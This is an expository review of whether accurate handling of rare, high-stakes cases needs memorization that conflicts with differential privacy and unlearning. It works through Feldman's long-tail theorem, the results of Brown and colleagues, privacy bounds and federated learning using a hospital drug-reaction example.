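# Whether handling rare high-stakes situations requires memorization that conflicts with privacy and unlearning

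## Background: rare cases, memorization, differential privacy and unlearning

Machine-learning models are often trained on records of particular people. Differential privacy and unlearning are two ways to limit what a model keeps from such a record. Differential privacy limits, during training, how much any one record can change the finished model. Unlearning removes the effect of chosen records after training, usually because somebody has asked for deletion. Some results in learning theory suggest that both reduce accuracy, mainly on rare cases, where a model may have only one or two examples to learn from. If some of those rare cases are also dangerous, protecting privacy conflicts with safety.

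Suppose a hospital trains a model on 50,000 patient records to warn doctors of harmful drug reactions. Only one patient in the data had a particular very rare, life-threatening reaction, and the trained model flags the pattern. A year later, she asks the hospital to delete her data, as data-protection law in many countries allows. The hospital has to decide what to do about the model as well as the database. If it removes every effect of her record from the model, the model might miss the reaction in the next patient who has it.

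The worry that it will rests on a chain of four claims, and a critic can attack the chain at any link.

1. *A model needs memorized examples to be accurate on rare cases.* Against this, the model might work out the answer from commoner reactions to related drugs, or the hospital might pool its data with others until it has thirty such patients instead of one.
2. *What the model memorizes is personal.* The useful part may be only the link between a drug and a reaction, which is a medical fact and would hold if this patient had never existed.
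3. *Privacy protections and deletion remove it.* Weak settings of differential privacy leave room for a good deal of memorization, and some methods of unlearning leave traces behind.
4. *The model then fails where failure is gravest.* The lost accuracy may fall on cases that are rare and harmless, such as an odd photograph of a bird, and a hospital can have a doctor check the unusual ones.

A *rare high-stakes situation*, the subject of the fourth claim, is one that makes up a small share of the cases a system encounters and in which a wrong output does grave harm. These two conditions are separate, and most of the theory concerns only rarity.

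### Rare cases and the long tail

The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models it by treating each class as a mixture of *subpopulations*, or groups of similar cases. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each combination can be a subpopulation. Subpopulations depend on the features the learning algorithm uses, so they may not match any category a person would name.

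A *singleton* is the only training example from its subpopulation, like the patient's record in the hospital example. Singletons can be common. Feldman finds that about 17% of examples are singletons when 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common, and so on).

Some singletons are more useful than others. An *atypical example* comes from a rare subpopulation that will recur often enough to be useful, which for Feldman means about once in every n cases, where n is the size of the training set. An *outlier* comes from a subpopulation that will almost never recur. With 50,000 records, a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000 is atypical, and a reaction that affects one in 50 million is an outlier. Because a single record isn't enough to tell the two apart, Feldman proves that near-optimal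 accuracy on long-tailed data requires memorizing both.

The word "rare" also covers three situations that have little to do with one another. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, separate them with the help of some pictures of lobsters:

- A rare class is a whole label with few examples. In the hospital this is the dangerous reaction itself, if it has its own diagnosis code.
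- An atypical member of a common class is a lobster half lost in background clutter, in a data set with plenty of clear lobsters. The hospital's equivalent is a heart attack without chest pain, among thousands of heart attacks with it.
- A mislabelled example is a crab with the label "lobster", or an ordinary rash that a clerk has coded as the dangerous reaction.

These cases can look much the same during training, because in each one the model tends to get the example wrong until it fits that example individually. But they have different remedies. Engineers can show a rare class to the model more often or give it more weight. Li and colleagues recommend better feature learning or more training images of the same sort for the cluttered lobster, and a corrected label for the crab. They criticize existing work for often confusing the last two, so that a filter meant to catch errors discards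 valid rare cases. The same confusion would spoil any estimate of how much privacy protection harms a model, because forgetting the miscoded rash probably does no harm, while forgetting the painless heart attack may remove something a patient will need.

### Three senses of memorization

*Label memorization* is the rise in a model's chance of answering a training example correctly that comes from having trained on that very example. Feldman's formula compares two trainings:

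mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

Here A is the learning algorithm, S the training set, xᵢ the input of example i, yᵢ its label, and h the resulting model. The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random, so the same data can yield somewhat different models.

Suppose the hospital trains 100 models with the patient's record and 100 without it. When tested on her record, 95 of the models trained on it flag the reaction, compared with 10 of the others. The memorization score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, well above the 0.5 that Feldman offers as a reasonable threshold for calling a label memorized. For a patient with a common rash, the two counts might be 99 and 98, giving a score of 0.01. The models trained on that record fit it too, but nearly all of them would have got it right without it. Perfect accuracy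 on the training data therefore doesn't prove memorization.

The same subtraction works for a case outside the training data. The result is called *influence*, the change in accuracy on one test case caused by including one training example. If 80% of the models with the patient's record catch the reaction in the next patient, and 10% of the models without it do, her record has an influence of 0.70 on that case. Influence is the relevant measure for safety because it concerns new patients, while label memorization concerns a patient the hospital has already treated.

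With language models, memorization usually means *verbatim memorization*, a model's ability to reproduce stretches of its training text when prompted. It is the most visible privacy problem of the three because the reproduced text can include home addresses.

*Excess memorization* is more abstract. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measure it in bits, as the information a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what it holds about the distribution they came from:

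excess memorization = I(model; training data) − I(model; distribution)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another. The measure here excludes facts about the distribution, such as that a certain drug can cause a certain reaction, but includes details such as the day one patient came into hospital. If all 365 days of a known year are equally likely and someone could recover the exact day from the model, that field alone adds about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365).

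A model can memorize in one of these senses and not in another. The hospital's model outputs only "reaction" or "no reaction", so it cannot recite a record, yet its label memorization for the patient is 0.85. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training record and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. It has a great deal of excess memorization because it contains every detail of every patient with the common rash, but leaving out any one of those patients would hardly ever change an answer. A language model that names the capital of a country may be repeating its training text word for word, but Feldman and colleagues treat such knowledge as relevant to the task and not as excess.

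Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1000, which a model can do without ever having seen that exact sequence. They also trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on strings from an artificial grammar and compared two measures of memorization on three strings of different frequency. The first measure counts a string as memorized once the model can reproduce it well enough. By that measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The second measure compares training with and without the string, and it reversed the order. Frequent strings share more of their structure with the rest of the data, so the model can do well on them without having seen them. Finding that a language model recites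 mostly common text is therefore weak evidence about whether it depends on individual examples for rare cases.

The first two claims in the chain therefore connect only if they use "memorization" in the same sense. Evidence that a model must memorize a label does not show that anyone can extract the record behind it.

### Differential privacy and the privacy unit

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a guarantee about a procedure, here the training of a model, and it holds if adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a set factor, plus a small allowance. In the standard form, which Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) use in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, a procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

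Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set of outcomes E and every two data sets S and S′ that differ in one unit. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that picks one person out of n and publishes that person's data in full can still pass if δ is larger than 1/n. Near and Darais (2023) give this warning in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, which issued a final version in 2025. For neural networks the usual method is DP-SGD, which caps each example's effect on an update and adds noise.

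The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. These numbers are more telling when translated into how well an attacker could guess whether a given patient was in the training data. If all we know is that ε = 8 and δ is one in 100,000, an attacker willing to be wrong about 10% of the people who were not in the data might correctly identify more than 99.9% of those who were. But the noise in DP-SGD protects better than that single pair of numbers implies. For one image classifier trained at ε = 8, Gomez and colleagues calculate that such an attacker could correctly identify at most 61%. The same kind of conversion at ε = 1 gives about 16%, not much better than the 10% expected from blind guessing.

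These ceilings also apply to label memorization, because "the model flags the reaction on this patient's record" is an outcome like any other. When her record was left out of training, 10% of the hospital's models flagged the reaction. With her record included and noise like that in the calculations above, at most about 16% could flag it at ε = 1 and at most 61% at ε = 8. Her memorization score could therefore be no higher than 0.06 at ε = 1 or 0.51 at ε = 8, compared with 0.85 without privacy. Claims that differential privacy prevents memorization should specify ε, because ε = 1 almost entirely prevents the models from memorizing her label, while ε = 8 still allows quite a lot of memorization.

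There is no settled view on which ε is good enough. Near and Darais call values up to 1 conservative and say the picture is "less clear" above that, though they note that many deployments use values between 1 and 20. Kulynych writes in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* that people in machine learning generally accept any value under 10. They tolerate such values partly because the guarantee covers the worst case and holds even against an attacker who already knows every record but one. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* that this may be more protection than is needed against attackers in practice.

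Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning general facts, including facts that reveal something about a person who never contributed data. If forty patients in the hospital's data had the dangerous reaction, a model could learn the pattern under a fairly strict guarantee, since removing any one of them would change little. Learning the pattern under such a guarantee becomes difficult when only one patient or a handful had the reaction.

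The *privacy unit* is what a differential privacy guarantee protects as one item, such as an image, a patient or a sequence of text. The choice of unit matters because one patient can have several records. Suppose the hospital trains with ε = 1 per record, and the patient with the reaction has eight records. Guarantees for several records add up, so in the worst case her own protection is only ε = 8, and δ grows as well. If the hospital takes the patient as the unit, she gets the full ε = 1, but the model can learn correspondingly less from her. The same problem arises in a language model when one person's phone number appears in twenty text sequences and the unit is the sequence. If two studies use different units, the same ε = 8 may therefore mean quite different degrees of protection and quite different obstacles to learning a rare case.

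### Unlearning

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the *forget set*. The standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Because training is random, a fair test compares the distribution of models produced by unlearning with the distribution produced by retraining, rather than two individual models. *Exact unlearning* meets this standard, either by retraining the whole model or by designing training so that only the affected part has to be rebuilt. *Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing model so that it comes close to the standard without fully meeting it.

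In the hospital example, the forget set is one record. Models trained without that record flag the reaction on it 10 times in 100, so successful unlearning has to lower the rate from 95 in 100 to 10. This drop of 0.85 is, by definition, the label memorization score, so the third claim in the chain is true for exact unlearning and this sense of memorization. The next patient's chance of a correct warning also falls, from 80 in 100 to 10, and that drop is the influence of the deleted record. These figures are invented, and the real ones have to be measured by experiment.

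Using retraining as the standard also rules out forgetting too much. A model that never flagged the reaction on the deleted record would be further from the retrained models than one that flagged it 10 times in 100, and the gap might reveal the deletion. If the patient with the common rash asks for deletion, the model should still recognize the rash, because models trained without that patient recognize it 98 times in 100.

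Both protections compare training with and without a person's data. Differential privacy limits the effect of everyone's data in advance, while unlearning applies only to people who ask and, in its exact form, removes all effect of their data. If a hospital relies on unlearning alone, its model keeps the rare cases it has memorized until one of those patients makes a request. With differential privacy, the hospital accepts a limit on each person's effect from the start. If it trains with a small ε and takes the patient as its unit, its model is already close to what retraining without any one patient would give, so a single request leaves little to undo. The model may be less close to a retrained one as requests accumulate, for the same reason that having eight records weakens one patient's protection.

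## The view that accuracy on rare cases requires memorization

On many standard benchmarks, the most accurate models fit nearly all of their training data. Neural networks often fit 95% or more of their training examples while getting only 50–80% of new cases right. The same training methods can fit over 90% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even after researchers replace every label with a random one. Textbook theory nonetheless treats such a close fit as a fault and recommends regularization, which penalizes complicated models to keep them from fitting errors and oddities in the data.

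Feldman explains this by arguing that unusual examples contain the only information about many rare cases, and that no algorithm can identify which of these examples it can safely ignore. He proves this for a simplified model of data, and several later claims about privacy and rare cases build on his proof.

### Unknown frequencies

Feldman reduces the world to N subpopulations. In the basic version each one is a single point, with no notion of one point lying near another. A learning task then arises as follows:

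1. Each subpopulation gets a frequency, picked at random from a fixed list called the prior. A rescaling makes the frequencies add up to 1.
2. Each subpopulation gets a correct label, and the choice of labels is independent of the frequencies.
3. The learning algorithm receives n labelled examples, which turn up in proportion to the frequencies.

The prior fixes roughly how many subpopulations are common and how many are rare, but not which ones. The only evidence of whether a subpopulation is common or rare is how often it appears in the sample, and every singleton appears exactly once.

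Adapted to the hospital's 50,000 records, one of Feldman's examples has just two frequencies of reaction. Half of all cases come from 25,000 kinds of reaction that each affect one patient in 50,000. The other half come from 1.25 billion kinds that each affect one patient in 2.5 billion, which is unrealistic for drug reactions but less so for unusual photographs. The hospital's records will then include about 9,200 singletons from the first group and 25,000 from the second. The 9,200 are worth learning from because each kind recurs about once in every 50,000 cases, while the 25,000 are practically worthless. But the hospital can't tell which group a singleton belongs to, since each kind has left exactly one record, so it knows only that each has a 27% chance of being useful. If memorizing a useless record does no harm, as in this model, the hospital should memorize them all.

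An algorithm given the true frequencies could skip the worthless records and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. Feldman calculates that an algorithm given only the prior loses more than 13 percentage points if it fits just half of its training examples.

The standard bounds theorists use to decide how closely a model should fit its data do not account for this. A bound that does not depend on the prior must hold even if every singleton is an outlier, so it always counts against fitting singletons.

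### The price of an unfitted singleton

The key quantity in the theorem is τ₁, the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has exactly one example in the training set:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that such a subpopulation turns up exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula is an average of α weighted by that chance. Feldman proves that for every learning algorithm

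expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons not fitted)

An example is "not fitted" if the trained model gives the wrong answer on it. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations with two examples, three examples and so on. The comparison is with the best any algorithm could do on the same sample, which may be far from perfect.

The proof assumes that labels and frequencies are independent. Getting a singleton's label wrong is therefore no evidence of how common its subpopulation is, so that subpopulation still accounts for an expected share τ₁ of future cases, and the model gets all of them wrong. Adding up these shares gives the bound. Without needing the prior, the best algorithm fits every example it has and gives the most likely label for subpopulations missing from the sample.

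Feldman calculates the added error for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations under Zipf's law, where about 17% of examples are singletons. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so each unfitted singleton adds one error in roughly 106,000 future cases. Getting all of the roughly 8,500 singletons wrong would raise the error rate by 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, guessing is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the increase to about 7 points. The best possible algorithm already errs on about 15% of cases, because many subpopulations never appear in the sample, so an algorithm that can only guess on singletons would err on about 22%. With two classes, the best possible error rate is 8.5%, and guessing on singletons adds 4 points.

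### What the argument assumes

Failing to fit singletons substantially reduces accuracy only if the long tail puts a good deal of weight on subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Suppose the hospital sees only common reactions, with hundreds of records each, and freak reactions that will practically never recur. Its data may still contain thousands of singletons. But if the freak reactions have frequencies of at most 1/(2n²), and a wide enough gap separates them from the common ones, Feldman proves that an algorithm that fits no singletons loses at most 1/n in accuracy. The argument therefore applies to cases rare enough to appear once in the training data but common enough to recur. A disaster that happens once in a hundred million cases contributes almost nothing to the bound for a data set of 50,000. Its severity makes no difference, because the theorem weights all errors equally.

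Another assumption is that one example informs the model's predictions on its whole subpopulation. This is automatic in the basic version, where a subpopulation is a single point, but not with photographs or patients, because no two are identical. Feldman points out that anyone could alter a model to give wrong answers only on its exact training examples. Such a model would fit none of them and lose almost no accuracy. The argument therefore depends on what Feldman calls coupling, which means that the model's predictions on a training example resemble its predictions on other members of the same subpopulation. The strength of the coupling, λ, runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the accuracy lost by not fitting the examples. If λ is 0.5, the 7-point loss becomes 3.5 points.

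Coupling clearly holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier when subpopulations form tight, well-separated clusters. Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers when the data have many more dimensions than examples. For deep networks, he argues only by analogy, saying that their last layer behaves somewhat like both of these methods. He and Chiyuan Zhang later ran experiments on image data to test whether deep networks generalize from single examples.

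The theorem implies that memorization is necessary only if the labels are also hard to predict from the rest of the data. If the hospital's model could infer the dangerous reaction from related drugs, it would get the patient's record right without memorizing it. This difficulty depends on whether the algorithm in use can find the pattern. Even if a simple rule exists, memorization is still the only way to fit the singleton when no practical method would discover that rule.

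The argument still holds, though less strongly, when some labels are wrong. Fitting a singleton's label is still the best choice as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. If random labels replace a fifth of the true ones, the bound on the extra error from not fitting singletons falls by at most a fifth. But memorizing a mislabeled record can do harm when the record belongs to a well-populated subpopulation. If a clerk miscodes one rash among a hundred similar ones, the other ninety-nine supply the right answer.

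### What follows for differential privacy

Consider a singleton whose label could equally well be any of k possibilities, given everything else in the data. If someone labelled that record at random before training, the model would match the true label only by luck, with probability 1/k. Restoring the true label changes one record, so under differential privacy it can multiply that probability by at most e^ε and add at most δ. The chance that a private model fits the singleton is therefore no more than e^ε/k + δ. Putting this into the theorem gives

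excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of singletons) × (1 − e^ε/k − δ)

The corollary assumes only a weak form of privacy, which protects the label alone and covers a single prediction instead of the whole model. The same bound therefore applies to any stronger form.

For the Zipf example, ignoring δ, the guaranteed loss in percentage points is as follows.

| ε | 2 labels | 10 labels | 1,000 labels |
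|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound reaches zero when e^ε equals the number of labels, at an ε of about 0.7 for two labels, 2.3 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand. The corollary therefore does not imply any loss for a yes-or-no diagnosis at ε = 1.

Privacy may still reduce accuracy at ε = 1, because the formula ignores the protection that DP-SGD gives beyond the pair (ε, δ). With noise like that in Gomez and colleagues' image classifier, if models get a record right 10% of the time without training on it, training on it raises that to at most 61% at ε = 8. A private model would then get at least 39% of singletons wrong when there are ten equally likely labels, and the loss in the Zipf example would be at least 3 points instead of the zero in the table.

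Equal likelihood is also a generous assumption for the cases that matter most here, because a dangerous reaction is usually a surprising label. Suppose only 1% of models trained without the patient's record would flag the reaction. At ε = 1, the definition of differential privacy limits that figure to at most about 2.7% when her record is included. The same limit applies to the next patient like her if the starting figure is also 1%. The averaged bound is of little use here, since a model can do well on average by always predicting the most likely label.

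The corollary also applies to subpopulations with a few examples, but it weakens quickly. With three examples, e^ε becomes e^(3ε), so for ten labels the bound vanishes at an ε of about 0.8, a third of the value for singletons.

### Why small groups lose most

A limit on memorization reduces accuracy more for a group with less data, because more of its subpopulations appear only once. Feldman illustrates this with two groups, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. Each has ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. When every memorization score is limited to 0.5 or less, the larger group loses about 1.5 points of accuracy and the smaller about 3.5. In this setting, differential privacy at an ε of about 1.8 causes the same losses.

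The accuracy a group loses under privacy protection depends on its variety as well as its size. If two groups each contribute 50,000 examples, a group with 25,000 subpopulations loses about 3.1 points, while one with 5,000 loses 1.5. A hospital with plenty of records from elderly patients could therefore still serve them worse under privacy protection if their illnesses combine in more ways. Feldman suggests weaker privacy for the groups that lose most, where the gain in accuracy justifies the extra risk, but this would reduce protection for the people whose records are easiest to identify.

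Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, use the same idea to show that a low overall error can hide a much higher error on a minority group. Their distributions have a few common subpopulations and a very large number of rare ones, and the rare ones together form the minority group. They consider private algorithms with ε below 1.11 that make no mistakes on any subpopulation appearing more than once in the data. For some of these distributions, such an algorithm has an overall error below 2.5% while its error on the minority group is at least 50 percentage points higher. For example, if the minority group makes up 3% of cases and the model fails on 60% of them, those errors add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall error.

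The proof shows only that such distributions exist, so a particular data set may not have a gap of 50 points. Privacy also isn't responsible for the whole gap, because the proof counts errors on minority subpopulations that are missing from the sample as well as on those that appear once, and a non-private algorithm would also have to guess on the missing ones. The result is still a good reason to distrust a privacy evaluation that reports only average accuracy. A small gap between groups isn't reassuring by itself either, because Sanyal and colleagues also prove that the gap can close under very strict privacy if overall accuracy is allowed to fall.

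### When a model must keep the whole example

Feldman's theorem concerns the memorization of labels. It leaves open whether a hospital's model could keep only the link between a drug and a reaction and forget everything else about the patient. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks where an accurate model must also memorize irrelevant information from its training data.

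One task Brown and colleagues study is a simplified version of text prediction. Each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example is an opening stretch of that string, of random length, with some bits flipped by noise, and the model has to predict the next bit of other stretches. When the training data contain only one stretch from a string (a singleton), the model may later have to predict any bit in it, so an accurate model needs all of them. Nothing distinguishes the flipped bits from the true ones, so the model has to keep the noise too. Brown and colleagues prove that as a model's error approaches the lowest achievable, it must hold nearly all the information in its singletons that the distribution doesn't already supply.

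The other task is closer to diagnosis. Each record has d yes-or-no features. Each subpopulation fixes the values of a small random subset of them, and the rest are coin flips. The model has to identify the subpopulation a new record belongs to. For example, suppose a reaction always produces the same values for 170 of 1,000 features, while the other 830 vary at random from patient to patient. With one patient on record, any of the 1,000 might be a sign of the reaction, so the natural strategy is to compare new patients with the entire record. The proof for this task is slightly weaker. It shows that a near-optimal model must hold at least a constant fraction of all the bits in the data, most of them irrelevant to the task. With more patients per reaction, the model can pick out the signs as the features that always agree and drop the rest.

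A model can hold information that nobody can extract, so the group also ran an experiment. They generated 500 records of 1,000 features from 500 subpopulations, with about 17% of the features fixed in each subpopulation. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer. An attacker who could query the model and knew a singleton's label then tried to reconstruct the record. One attack sets each feature in turn to whichever value raises the model's confidence in that label. It recovered the logistic regression's singletons essentially without error and got 6% of the bits wrong for the neural network. A second attack, which takes a vote over many random inputs, reduced the neural network's error rate to 2.3%.

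About 750 updates into one training run, the neural network still misclassified almost every new record from the singleton subpopulations, but the attack could already recover nearly 90% of the bits in the singletons themselves. The network had memorized the private details well before it gained any of the accuracy that is supposed to justify memorizing them.

Differential privacy conflicts much more sharply with these tasks than with Feldman's. Under a guarantee for each record, a model can hold only about 2ε bits of information per record, plus small terms that depend on δ. At ε = 8 that is perhaps two dozen bits at most, whether the record is a hundred bits long or a million. An accurate model must hold more information about longer records, so no fixed ε allows accuracy once records are long enough. Brown and colleagues conclude that near-optimal accuracy on these tasks is impossible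 even when ε is too large to give meaningful protection.

How well these results apply to real data depends mainly on the assumption that subpopulations are independent, so that learning about one doesn't help with any other. Illnesses are connected in many ways, and a model that had learned which features usually matter would have less need to memorize the rest. Brown and colleagues call independence "a significant simplification" for language or images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it, but they don't prove any. The theorems also concern what information a model contains, and don't guarantee that an attacker with realistic computing power could recover it. The successful attacks were on small models and artificial data. Finally, the results require the number of examples to stay roughly proportional to the number of subpopulations. If it grows much faster,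 the singletons disappear, and so does most of the need to memorize.

For the hospital, the result shows that memorizing something useful can also mean memorizing something personal, but it doesn't show that this is always so. Where doctors already know which features of a record could be relevant to a drug reaction, they can remove the others before training.

### Whether large models can be both accurate and secure

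*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest claim in this line of work, arguing that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure. Secure here means that the model protects the privacy of people in its training data and resists deliberate corruption through false data. The paper therefore calls for a moratorium on rushed deployment and asks regulators to presume that large models break the law until their developers show otherwise.

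Their argument about memorization starts from the claim that large models do best when they fit their training data completely, and they cite both Feldman and Brown and colleagues for the view that this may be necessary. The data come from users, who differ greatly. At each training step, every user's data yield a gradient, a list of d numbers giving the adjustment to each of the model's d parameters that would suit that user best. Training averages these gradients over N users. They reason that if nobody can compute this average both privately and accurately, nobody can train the model both privately and accurately either.

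For the average itself there are proven limits. If Δ is the greatest length a user's list can have, then for any private method there are inputs on which the squared error is at least about

d × Δ² / N²

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on ε and δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow as the square root of d, which turns the bound into d²/N². Accuracy would then need far more users than parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters would need trillions of users. A similar bound covers false data. If one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, they calculate that no method can guarantee a squared error below about a million.

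These limits are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The bound rules out a method that privately solves every learning problem, because such a method could also compute private averages. It leaves open whether training a language model is one of the problems that can't be solved privately. The privacy bound also shows only that some bad set of inputs exists, and real gradients may be nothing like it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more careful in their text than in their title, and write that secure training is "unlikely to be easier" than secure averaging.

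The other gap is that the error is small relative to the longest list a user can have. The squared error is a million, but they assume that the squared length of a user's list can be a trillion, so the error is about a thousandth of the greatest length. This means that if one user in a thousand is malicious, those users can shift the average by about a thousandth of that length. A small shift in a carefully chosen direction may still be dangerous, but the bound doesn't establish that.

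The same check changes the privacy argument. With a trillion parameters and a billion users, the error's squared length, d²/N², is again a million, so its length is a thousandth of the greatest length. The importance of this error depends on how similar the users' lists are. If they have much in common, the average is nearly as long as each list and the error is trivial. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average has a squared length of only about a thousand, far less than the error's.

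The argument therefore depends on how much users differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secure when users' data are alike, and they call differences between users the bottleneck. Their evidence is that people write in recognizable styles and would complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player with different names. But people also share a grammar, a vocabulary and many common facts, and their gradients should largely agree on these. Strict privacy for each user would remove whatever only one or a few users contribute, including the rare drug reaction. The argument thus gives some support to the narrower claim that privacy reduces accuracy on rare cases, but it doesn't establish that a large model with strong privacy must be inaccurate in general.

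## The view that the conflict comes from scarce data

The results of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues are strongest when a rare case appears only once in the training data. This suggests a less pessimistic view, in which memorization is needed because the data contain too few examples of a kind. Feldman and colleagues calculate how quickly this need falls as examples are added.

### How much memorization each extra example saves

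They study whether a new case belongs to a particular cluster, such as patients with one rare reaction, or to the general background. Half of the test cases come from each. The learning algorithm gets n examples from the cluster. It needs none from the background because it is given that distribution.

In the Gaussian version of the task, each case is a list of d measurements. For background cases, these are pure noise. For members of the cluster, every measurement is shifted slightly towards the cluster's centre. A single measurement is weak evidence of membership, but an algorithm that uses all d together can recognize new members with 99% accuracy after seeing one example.

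The argument that this requires memorization has four steps:

1. A model that sorts new cases correctly must hold some information about them. To get the error rate down to one in three, it needs about a third of a bit about a typical new member of the cluster.
2. All of that information has to come through the training examples. By a standard result called the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information, so the model must hold at least as much about its training examples as about the new member.
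3. Two members of the cluster resemble each other only faintly, which allows a *strong* data processing inequality. Each bit the model holds about its training examples gives it at most ρ bits about a new member, where ρ is roughly n/d. With one example and 10,000 measurements, a bit about the first patient is worth a ten-thousandth of a bit about the next.
4. Some of what the model holds describes the cluster itself and so doesn't count as excess. A second strong inequality limits this share to τ, which is roughly n/√d and therefore small when examples are few.

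Putting these together gives

excess memorization ≥ constant × (1 − τ)/ρ ≈ d/n

A simple algorithm comes close to this minimum when n is at most about √d. It averages the n examples, keeps only about d/n of the averaged measurements, and checks how well a new case matches them. Averaging cancels some of the variation specific to each patient, so fewer measurements are enough.

Memorization falls much faster in Brown and colleagues' diagnosis task, where the cluster fixes about √d of the d yes-or-no features. The excess is about d/2²ⁿ, for n up to about log d. The model can discard most of the irrelevant features by comparing records, because five patients will all agree on an irrelevant feature only one time in 16.

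The table shows both rates for d = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Examples (n) | Gaussian task, total bits | Gaussian task, bits per record | Sparse yes-or-no task, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 1,111 | 156 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 400 | 10 |

The missing constants make comparisons across a row unreliable, but each column shows how fast memorization falls. For the sparse task, the proof also subtracts a term that is larger than most of these figures when d is only 10,000, so that column illustrates the rate and isn't a proven minimum. The per-record column, which divides the total by n, matters most for privacy. In the Gaussian task, having five patients instead of one reduces the total fivefold but the average patient's exposure 25-fold.

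These rates also roughly indicate when differential privacy stops being an obstacle. At ε = 1, the limit of about 2ε bits per record allows a private model about 10 bits for five records, far short of the 2,000 that the Gaussian task requires. The limit and the requirement meet at about 70 records, or 25 at ε = 8. In the sparse task, they meet at about five records even at ε = 1. If the reaction affects one patient in 50,000, a hospital would need data on 3.5 million patients to find 70 cases and on 250,000 to find five. Having enough records removes one barrier, but it doesn't prove that an accurate private method exists.

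People who think the conflict is temporary can cite this result, because the amount of memorization required falls steeply as data grows. Those who think it is real can reply that, in the Gaussian task, more data is the only way to memorize less without losing accuracy, so a hospital with a single case can't avoid the conflict by choosing a better algorithm.

Collecting enough data to eliminate most singletons also doesn't eliminate the need to memorize. Suppose there are 50,000 equally common kinds of reaction. With 540,000 records, hardly any kind appears only once, so Brown and colleagues' bound no longer implies much memorization. But each kind has only about 11 records, and Feldman and colleagues prove that if the clusters are Gaussian, an accurate model must still hold roughly d/11 bits for each kind.

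Language models show a similar decline when they train on more text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how much information each stored about its training text beyond what a much larger reference model would predict. This amount rose as the training text grew until it reached the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, and then fell as the model began to learn general patterns.

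However, they varied the total amount of text, not the number of examples of each rare kind, and a model that memorizes little on average can still memorize some examples in full. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text has room for only about one bit per 500 tokens. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so the same model could store millions of them.

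### Pooling records across institutions

The most direct way to get more examples is to combine records from several hospitals. Privacy law often makes this difficult, so many projects use *federated learning*, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends back only the updated model for averaging.

Brull, Aguti and colleagues (2025), in *Training Together, Diagnosing Better*, tried this with 90 patients who had a rare muscle disease, at one site in the United States and one in Britain. The model had to identify the type of mutation from microscope images. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.75 and 0.58 for models trained at the American and British sites alone. But the test set contained only 24 images, so the gain over the American model amounts to about two more correct answers. The evidence is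 broader for models that judge whether a genetic variant causes disease. *Federated learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants* reports that federated models generally matched or beat models trained on centralized data.

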